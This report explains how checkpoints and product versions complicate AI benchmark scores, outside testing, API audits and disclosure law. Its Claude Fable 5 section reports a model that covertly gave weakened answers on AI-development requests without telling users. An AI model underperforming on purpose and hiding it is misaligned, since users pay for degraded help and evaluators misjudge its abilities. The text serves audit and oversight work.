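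Computing power is probably the main explanation. OpenAI's December announcement also included a much lower score for o3, about 10% or less, which received far less attention. So the released model may have been no worse at mathematics than the preview under ordinary conditions. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the production version was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, and that its benchmark results might therefore differ.

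Later scores are also hard to compare with these. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If an answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for a correct answer, so the same checkpoint could score differently before and after the update.

o3's preview scores misled potential customers more than they misled safety testers, because the safety results in the April card came from later versions. ARC Prize added a warning to its December article on the day o3 was released, but customers who remembered only the December headlines would have expected a better model than they could buy.

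### What developers give evaluators

By o3, OpenAI was describing its tests more clearly. It tested checkpoints throughout training, then ran a final set of automated Preparedness tests on the launch candidates, the versions it expected to release. Outside evaluators received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates. But the system card attributes METR's findings to "earlier checkpoints" without identifying them. OpenAI also combined results from several checkpoints in one comparison of the models' responses to images, so readers can't tell whether the last checkpoint was safer than the first.

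The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, surveyed developers about their testing. It asked who had carried out outside tests and which risks the tests covered, but not which model version the testers had used. OpenAI volunteered that information for o3, repeating in its reply that evaluators had received both early checkpoints and launch candidates. At least one evaluator had continuous access for more than two weeks. Some had used a version without safety filters or a helpful-only version.

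OpenAI also told the institute that evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from testing before release, but could freely publish results from tests on the deployed model. An evaluator who found a difference between the two sets of results would therefore need approval to include the pre-release results in a published comparison.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported that its evaluators had more than three weeks to test the model with safety filters disabled, but it declined to name the evaluators. It also wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share the model, so the tests may not have taken place yet. Elon Musk's company xAI said it had commissioned no independent tests of dangerous capabilities before release.

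Anthropic reports results from the final snapshots by default. This is easier for readers, who can assume that a result describes the released weights and then look for exceptions.

Epoch AI avoids much of the problem by publishing its own results only for models it can run itself. In one comparison, most of its GPQA scores closely matched those that developers had reported. Serious mismatches therefore seem uncommon on this benchmark, although GPQA is much simpler to run than a test of an agent. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and by up to 15% for another model. A discrepancy of that size between a developer's score and an outsider's is therefore weak evidence that they tested different checkpoints.

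Academic researchers sometimes keep better records than developers do. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) recorded the exact file version of every downloadable checkpoint and used dated snapshots of commercial models. When a developer began retiring a snapshot during the experiment, the researchers tested the old and new versions and reported the results separately.

#### The changing scores for GPT-6 Astra

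OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how hard it still was to know what a published score described. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, written for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. It first listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2% when OpenAI republished the page, and later as 4.2% again. An OpenAI spokesperson said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run". The company had revised the figures to give its best estimate of how the available models performed.

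Different checkpoints could explain some of the changes to Astra's scores. But OpenAI also changed the mathematics score it reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI had no unreleased checkpoints of that model to choose from, so those changes more likely came from a different source or different test settings.

At least one discrepancy came from a difference in reasoning budget. OpenAI raised the reported score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5% on a cybersecurity test, then considered changing it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The announcement warned generally that scores were "the maximum at any effort". The 11.5% might still be useful for a safety test because it shows what the model can do with more time to think, but 5.5% is the relevant figure for a customer choosing between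 Sol and Astra.

The software around the model, called the harness, made a much bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from ARC Prize. According to Forlini, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Disclosing the checkpoint wouldn't have helped readers much unless the harness was disclosed too.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the checkpoint, the settings and the grading method are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted developers to explain what had changed whenever they revised a score.

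### Testing early and testing again

A developer that waits for the final checkpoint before testing has little time to act on the results. Early tests can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still change the training or prepare safeguards. They also give outside evaluators time to learn how to get the best performance from a model, which mattered a great deal when METR tested o1. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's work on o3, METR argued that testing a fully trained model provides only limited assurance of safety, and that testing during development may also be important.

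An evaluator might reasonably prefer three weeks with a nearly finished model to three rushed days with the final one. The results can still justify a release if the developer leaves a large enough margin:

s + m < T

where s is the tested checkpoint's score on a dangerous skill, m is the most that later training or better use of the model might add, and T is the score at which the developer would become concerned. If T is 50%, a checkpoint that scores 20% leaves room for m to be almost 30 points. One that scores 45% leaves almost no room, and the developer should test the release version too.

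Nobody knows m in advance, and it may be hard to estimate from the checkpoint's score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an example from OLMo 2, an open model. Two checkpoints, from after about 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of training, both scored 3.5% on school mathematics. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the best result was 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one. These checkpoints were both at an early stage of development and much further apart than a near-final version and a release would be, so m should normally be far smaller just before a launch.

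It is also hard to predict which abilities will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared several ways of predicting which problems a new post-training run would help a model solve. The best method used an existing checkpoint that other developers had trained from the same base model. In the most careful comparison, the correlations were only 0.37 and 0.28 for the two base models, so the predictions explained about 14% and 8% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is random noise, and a developer continuing its own training run should be able to predict more. Still, a small average improvement could hide a large one on a few dangerous tasks.

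A margin works less well for behaviour, which a little fine-tuning can change even when it barely affects general knowledge. OpenAI was therefore right to run o1's refusal tests on the release version. But it ran none of the same tests on both that version and the earlier checkpoint, so it could have missed a capability gain in the last stage of training.

Automated tests can provide this overlap cheaply, as long as they are large enough. If a checkpoint solves a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about

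√(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints' scores is about seven percentage points, so a real improvement of five points could easily look like chance. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. Giving both checkpoints the same tasks reduces the noise further, because neither can get an easier set. Developers can't ask a panel of virologists to start again after every small update, but they can rerun the automated tests and bring the virologists back if the scores move by more than noise would explain.

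## What outsiders can detect from a model's outputs

An outsider who suspects that a developer is running an undisclosed variant can usually only send prompts and read the answers. A model picks each token partly at random, so its answers vary even when its weights stay the same. A few hundred answers are often enough to show that two services behave differently, but finding out why is much harder.

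### Comparing two sets of answers

The standard method is a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference model, such as one downloaded from Meta, and to the service being tested. The tester measures the distance between the two sets of answers and concludes that the models differ if the distance is larger than chance would normally produce.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. For a reference P and a service Q, it is

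D(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are two answers from P, y and y′ are two answers from Q, E is the average over all such pairs, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. D is positive when each model's answers resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's. If the models are identical, it averages zero.

Suppose the prompt is "The sea was" and each answer is one word. The reference returns "calm" three times and "grey" once, while the service returns "grey" three times and "calm" once. Within each set, three of the six pairs match, so the first two averages are both 0.5. Between the sets, six of the 16 pairs match, for an average of 0.375. D is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

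To find out whether 0.25 is large, the tester randomly splits the eight answers into two new sets of four and recalculates D. About 49% of the possible splits give 0.25 or more, so these four answers from each model are no evidence of a difference. With 40 answers from each model in the same proportions, D would be 0.48, and fewer than one split in 10,000 would give a D that high.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on open models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with about ten answers to each. Some of the altered models were quantised, meaning that their weights were stored as less precise numbers to save computing power, and others had a hidden watermark in their text. The test detected these changes in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false alarm rate of 5%. When the researchers swapped in a different model, the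 test detected every swap except some between closely related Llama models.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples, which is closer to making a domain variant. The test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data, even when they had fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. An outsider could therefore detect a fiction variant without asking it for fiction. For the same reason, a difference in one kind of writing is a poor guide to what the developer trained the model on.

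### Services that run someone else's model

Open models are the easiest to check, because anyone can download the original weights and use them as the reference. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested nine companies' services for four Llama models, a total of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one company's service for one model). Eleven of them gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. At the threshold the researchers used, fewer than one such result would be expected by chance. Each audit cost under a dollar.

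All of Perplexity's endpoints failed the tests, and all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The team published its code and data so others could repeat the tests.

The 11 failures do not prove that there were 11 secret checkpoints. Given a fragment about a book of interviews with horror film-makers, Perplexity's version of Llama kept naming the same publisher and year, while the original varied them. A lower temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) could have caused this without changing the weights, although the researchers had asked for the standard temperature. The distance between Perplexity's version and the original was about as large as the distance between Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, so the size of a difference is not a reliable guide to its cause.

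A provider could also try to avoid detection by sending only some requests to a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that if a provider sent a fifth of its requests to a quantised copy, the two-sample test would flag it no more often than an honest provider. For some smaller models, the test detected even complete replacement less than 20% of the time, far below the rate Gao and colleagues had reported.

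Other methods did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a model by its writing style. In earlier research, this approach had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, but on full and quantised versions of the same model it was right about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, because a system prompt telling it that it was Llama often changed its answer. The team also turned off randomness and looked for identical answers, but the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies.

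More recent work has focused on avoiding false accusations. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own temperature, system prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often such choices caused its audit to raise a false alarm. The audit also estimates what share of a service's answers came from another model.

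| What differed from the reference | Flagged as a substitution | Estimated share of answers from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 8% | 4% |
| Much higher temperature | 30% | 11% |
| No randomness | 60% | 30% |
| Reasoning effort | 61% | 14% |
| A different base model | 78% | 53% |

The correct share is zero in the first four rows and 100% in the last. The audit flagged a change in reasoning effort almost as often as a different model, so a flag alone would be weak evidence against a company that sells one model at several levels of effort. The estimated share separated the two cases better, but it missed almost half of the substituted answers.

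The same approach can work on outputs other than prose. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a two-sample test to the tools an agent chooses, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show. These methods could help customers who see only a fixed interface and can't control the sampling.

### Watching one service over time

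OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their main models' weights, so a tester has no reference copy but can still compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks and reported that its behaviour had changed over time. Critics objected that the three researchers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a change in ability. For example, a model that starts putting formatting marks around its code can fail an automatic test even if the code is as good as before.

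The study wasn't evidence of a secret replacement, since the versions it compared were openly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out. They monitored services that were supposed to stay the same. Instead of collecting long answers, they sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest choices. They then compared two periods using

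S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. If one token's average moves from −1.0 to −1.2 and another's from −2.0 to −1.9, S is (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. Shuffling the results between the two periods shows whether this is more than the usual fluctuation, as in the test with whole answers.

On small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Using it to check a service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test that Gao and colleagues used. All the methods were worse at detecting LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less.

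Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one in xAI's 14, on Grok 4. This is some evidence that OpenAI kept those models stable, but to avoid false alarms, the researchers counted only large, sudden shifts, so they would probably have missed updates as small as the ones they caught in the laboratory.

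The researchers couldn't tell what had caused the changes. In one case the token probabilities stayed the same, so the change seemed to involve only the software that converts tokens into text. When they asked companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, while xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

Many services don't provide the necessary probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter did, and Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the companies that didn't in March 2025. That September, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made this kind of monitoring more expensive there. OpenAI didn't add this requirement to its own API.

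### Why a difference doesn't identify a writing model

A monitor that sends only the letter "x" would miss a specialized writing model that a service used only for stories. A tester would have to send story prompts and have something to compare the answers with. If the developer has two products, the tester can compare their answers with each other. A two-sample test could probably distinguish Halden 3, an invented model, from its Story Mode within a few hundred answers, but it would not show whether Story Mode had its own weights or only a style prompt.

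Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third. Anyone monitoring Grok's answers could have mistaken the prompt changes for new weights. Quantisation, a new router or a stricter safeguard could cause the same confusion.

Even if the tester ruled out all of these and proved that the weights had changed, they would not know whether the developer had trained the new checkpoint on novels or made a general update that happened to improve the stories. A larger difference on fiction than on code would slightly favour training on novels. Gao and colleagues found that the test detected fine-tuning sooner when the prompts resembled the training data, but it also detected fine-tuning on unrelated data. An outsider can therefore establish that two products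 differ, and perhaps where they differ most, but would need the developer's records to call one of them a writing checkpoint.

Hardware could show whether two products use the same weights. Some processors can run a model in a sealed area and certify which weights they loaded. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 64 simultaneous requests, it slowed the service by less than 3%. A developer could use it to show that the model it sells is the one it tested, without publishing the weights. But only the developer can switch this on, and the certificate wouldn't show what the weights were trained to do.

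### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that outsiders would have struggled to detect. When Fable's safeguards flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, they passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. For a narrow set of requests about building frontier AI models, Fable instead gave deliberately weakened answers without notifying anyone.

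*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage from the system card. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The methods Anthropic listed ranged from changing the prompt to light fine-tuning. If it used fine-tuning, a few requests went to slightly different weights under the same product name, which complicates its statement that Fable and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, had the same weights.

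A two-sample test would have been almost useless here. In a random sample of 250 ordinary requests, the chance that even one would be affected is about 7%, and one weak answer wouldn't change the result. A tester could have asked only about AI development, but would then have needed an unrestricted model for comparison, and only a small number of Anthropic's partners could use Mythos 5.

Outsiders learned of the restriction because Anthropic disclosed it in a paragraph of a 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that critics found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Even a customer who had read the whole card couldn't have known whether a particular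 poor answer was the best the model could do. An evaluator who watched Fable fail at an AI development task would have had the same problem, and might have concluded that the model was less capable than it was.

Anthropic said in the card that it worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical restriction would also stop the people most willing to break those terms. Anthropic later gave its reasons for hiding the restriction in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower, cause fewer false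 alarms and let Anthropic release the model sooner. This is a sensible engineering argument, but hiding the restriction left customers paying for weak answers without knowing it. Anthropic called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

The company reversed the policy within about a day and revised the card on 11 June. The restriction remained, but its apps now passed these requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user, while the API refused them and gave a reason. The card's changelog records the change, and a later section still describes the first version as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That section adds that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, which a tester could easily have mistaken for the model's own. Readers who want the original description need an older copy of the card or Willison's excerpt.

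#### Scoring a model with visible safeguards

Visible safeguards caused problems for evaluators as well. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 could take over partway through a task, and the tool recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

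Testers also had to decide how to count refusals. The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and neither measures the ability of Fable's weights alone. When Opus answered the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked, the score was 93.18%, the second best on Vals AI's list. When every refusal was marked wrong, it was 55.56%, in 94th place. The higher score is closer to what someone using Anthropic's app would get, and the lower one is closer to what a business would get through the API without the fallback to Opus turned on.

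Two products with the same weights can score differently on the same test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while Fable 5, which has the same weights, scored 84.3%. Fable's safeguards had handed over to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the attempts. An outsider who saw only the two scores might reasonably have guessed that Fable was a smaller or less thoroughly trained model.

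The safeguards also kept changing. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time and brought it back with a new classifier to block a jailbreak that had led to US export controls. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%. The product was still called Claude Fable 5. A tester who compared its biology answers from July and August could have concluded that Anthropic had quietly released a better model for biologists.

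## What laws, standards and leaderboard rules require developers to disclose

Testing two products can show that their answers differ, but usually only the developer's records can show why. The EU and California already require developers to disclose some of the information in those records, and New York will from 1 January 2027. These laws focus on severe or widespread harm, so they require developers to disclose far more about a biology model than about a fiction model.

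Suppose Halden, the invented developer, sells Halden 3 in Europe and the United States, and the model is large enough to fall under all three laws. Halden also has the fiction version behind Story Mode and the chatty version it entered on a leaderboard. It now adds a biology version trained on laboratory data and taught to refuse fewer requests.

### The European Union

#### Whether more training makes a new model

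The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally apply this label to a language model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, which its developer must assess and reduce.

The Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantisation and weight merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it defines "model" broadly. Under its definition, a model starts with its large pretraining run, and any later training by the same developer is part of the same model, even after release. Halden's three versions therefore all count as one model, Halden 3. Halden has to keep its documents up to date, but doesn't take on a full new set of duties each time it fine-tunes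 a version.

Specialist models that share a base checkpoint with the released model would also count as part of that model. A student model with its own pretraining run would be separate, even if it learned most of its skills from another model's answers.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees with them would probably have to argue its case in court.

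#### When someone else does the training

Different rules apply when another company or a hobbyist modifies the model. The Commission normally treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only if

C(modification) > C(original) / 3

where C is the amount of computing used for training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

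K2-Horizon's developers trained its largest model on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training, so someone fine-tuning it would need roughly 5.7 trillion more to reach this threshold. That is equivalent to over 42 million 100,000-word novels. By comparison, *Writing-RL* used about 12,000 examples to train its small writing models. A company that fine-tunes an open model for novelists will almost never reach the threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this is deliberate. Even a company that did reach it would only have to document its own changes and new training data.

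It is less clear whose version a model is when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's own service. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, and OpenAI keeps the weights when customers fine-tune its models. The 30 copies of GPT-4o that imitated famous authors might therefore have counted as OpenAI's versions, although the researchers chose the books and paid for the training.

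#### What developers have to write down

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, gives developers one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

The Code's transparency chapter applies to ordinary general-purpose models as well as the most powerful ones. It includes a form where the developer lists the names of the model's publicly available versions, its release date and any earlier model that it modifies. The developer must update the form for new versions and keep the old copies for ten years after the model's release.

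Businesses that build products on the model automatically receive the list of versions. They don't automatically receive the description of how the developer trained the model, which is meant for regulators who request it. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it. If Halden sells Story Mode only in its own app, other businesses have no reason to read the form, and a novelist who uses the app has no right to see it.

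The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Its glossary notes that one model can have many versions, including "versions fine-tuned for different purposes". Before release, the developer must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Among other things, the report must contain:

- a description of the versions that are on the market, in use or about to be released, and how their risks and safeguards differ
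- all test results relevant to those risks, and how scores compare across versions and settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the system prompt, and the topics on which the model should refuse instructions

These requirements would have addressed several complaints about o1's system card by requiring OpenAI to explain how the near-final checkpoint's results compared with those of other versions. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements and for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, but it doesn't expressly require developers to run every test on the exact weights they release. This margin is m in the earlier inequality s + m < T, and the Code gives no formula for choosing it.

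The word "use" could also bring internal specialist models into the report. The Code defines it to include the developer's own use, and separately calls for an account of how the model has helped to develop other models. So a developer that used an unreleased fiction model to help train another model would have some reason to mention it. But under the Code, the level of detail should be in proportion to the risk, so the Commission could reasonably decide that a specialist model with no bearing on systemic risk doesn't need its own entry.

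#### When a new version needs a new report

A developer must update its Model Report when something materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include material changes in capability or behaviour from further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed version. It doesn't need to repeat earlier work that still applies.

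Halden would almost certainly have to update its report to the AI Office for the biology version, because it has changed both what the model knows and what it refuses. It probably wouldn't have to do so for the fiction version. If the model was among Halden's most capable on the market, Halden would owe an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, including one for a model whose capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. The AI Office might therefore not hear about Story Mode for months after its launch.

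The Code also has a test for relying on another model's results, which is close to the argument OpenAI used for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. A version counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The version scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor increases that don't materially add to the risk.
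3. The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have been through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. If a version passes for a particular risk, the developer can skip independent testing for that risk. If the version passes for every risk, the developer doesn't need to publish a summary of its Model Report.

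The biology version would have trouble meeting the last two conditions if it scored higher on laboratory tests and refused less. It could still pass the test for cyberattack risk, because the Code applies it to each risk separately. This is a sensible way to handle variants. It is stricter than accepting an argument that the new training data was about something else, because the developer has to run at least some benchmarks.

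Every signatory to the Code must consider four risks, including harmful manipulation, which covers a much greater ability to persuade or deceive people on a large scale. This applies even though OpenAI's own framework no longer covers persuasion. Halden would therefore have to check whether training on fiction had made the fiction version better at manipulating people, particularly over a long conversation. A light benchmark might be enough to show that it hadn't.

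#### Outside testers

Developers must also give independent testers free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Such access would have helped anyone trying to measure Claude Fable 5 without its hidden restriction. Developers normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days after learning of it. For tests before release, 20 business days is a reasonable minimum for most methods under the Code, which is more time than METR had with o3.

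The public gets much less information than the AI Office. The developer must publish a summary of its Model Report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove commercially sensitive information. Assessing or reducing that risk would rarely require an account of how a fiction model was trained to write.

#### A leaderboard entry under EU rules

It isn't clear whether entering a model on a leaderboard counts as putting it on the market. The Act excludes models used for research or prototyping before their commercial release, but a model can be on the market even if it is free. A public website where Europeans talk to an experimental model resembles both pre-release research and a free product.

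The question matters less if Halden 3 is already on sale, because the experimental version is part of the same model and belongs in the next Model Report as a version in use. If Halden enters the experimental version before launch, the company can more easily argue that it is still doing research. Neither reading would require Halden to tell the people voting.

#### What is in force

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before the duties began, such as Llama 4 Maverick, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

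A 2026 law known as the AI Omnibus delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that it did not change the August start of enforcement. The law also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, had found the regulator very cooperative until then.

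The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. These channels may matter more for undisclosed versions than any disclosure form, because an employee can know about a second checkpoint that outsiders can usually only suspect.

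### California

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

The basic report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions and ways to contact the developer. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains this information. The law doesn't require developers to say which checkpoint they tested or which results came from a parent model.

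SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. Halden could set its threshold at a measurable increase in dangerous abilities, which would exclude the fiction version, or it could report every new set of weights.

This approach can cover changes that a fixed percentage of training compute would miss, because a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model refuse much less. But companies can choose different thresholds and all comply, so readers can conclude little from the lack of a report on a variant until they check the developer's definition. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law also leaves "material modification" undefined. That phrase applies to changes to the framework itself, which the developer must publish and justify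 within 30 days.

The biology version would probably need a report under any reasonable threshold. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The dangers it lists include helping someone make a biological weapon, but not producing poor creative writing.

The leaderboard version is probably exempt from SB 53's disclosure rules for deployed models. The law doesn't treat a model as deployed if the developer gives a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate it. Votes between anonymous answers look like evaluation, even though the voters may just want to use a chatbot for free. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban doesn't cover a misleading score for friendly conversation.

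California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but can't revise the law's key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A state department can only recommend that the legislature change them.

Smaller developers mostly fall outside the law. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed. A small roleplay model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations could still harm its users in other ways.

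### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's law. The original did not require a public transparency report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version requires one before or when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

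The contents listed in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* are almost the same as those of California's basic report, so Halden could probably publish one document for both states.

New York may still end up with a clearer rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as giving the state's financial regulator broad authority to write regulations. The regulator could use that authority to specify which modifications are substantial, perhaps by including any deliberate reduction in refusals. That rule would settle the biology case without affecting most fiction models.

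The federal government could override both states, but only through Congress or the courts. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as in tension with the administration's efforts to promote a single federal law.

An older federal law may be more useful to someone misled by a leaderboard score. It lets the Federal Trade Commission act against deceptive commercial practices, including those involving AI. A developer that advertised one version's score while selling another would risk such action, although a notice like the one in Meta's fine print would give it some defence.

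### Voluntary standards

#### Model cards, STREAM and the transparency index

Several voluntary standards address versions more directly than the laws do. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short document to accompany each released model. One of its first entries is the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, partly so that readers can compare models correctly. Novelists could learn from such a card that the fiction version is Halden 3 with extra training on short stories, which is more than any of the laws require developers to disclose.

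STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, includes an item on which model version was tested, so readers can tell whether the results describe the released model. OpenAI's expanded explanation of its o1 tests came much closer to meeting this item than the original card did. STREAM would help readers assess Halden's biology version, but it wasn't designed for tests of story writing or for chat scores.

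The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. Its original 2023 indicators included whether a developer explained how it numbered versions, published a log of changes and had a policy for withdrawing old models. In the 2025 edition the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may come from changes to the indicators rather than greater secrecy. The index scores each company on its flagship model, so a company could do well without disclosing a separate version for fiction.

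#### Companies' own rules for retesting

Developers' safety frameworks have usually based retesting on capability or computing power. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, meaning at least a fourfold increase in effective compute in risky domains or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

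Thresholds like these work reasonably well for a series of general models, but could miss a short training run that makes a model refuse less. OpenAI's April 2025 framework handled this better, at least on paper, because it also covered updates with unexpectedly large capability gains and deployment changes that meant earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied.

All three companies have since revised these policies or could do so, and none wrote its rules to address prose. Halden's fiction version would need new tests under these rules only if it also became more dangerous. SB 53 now requires a large developer to comply with any such framework it publishes.

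#### Leaderboard rules

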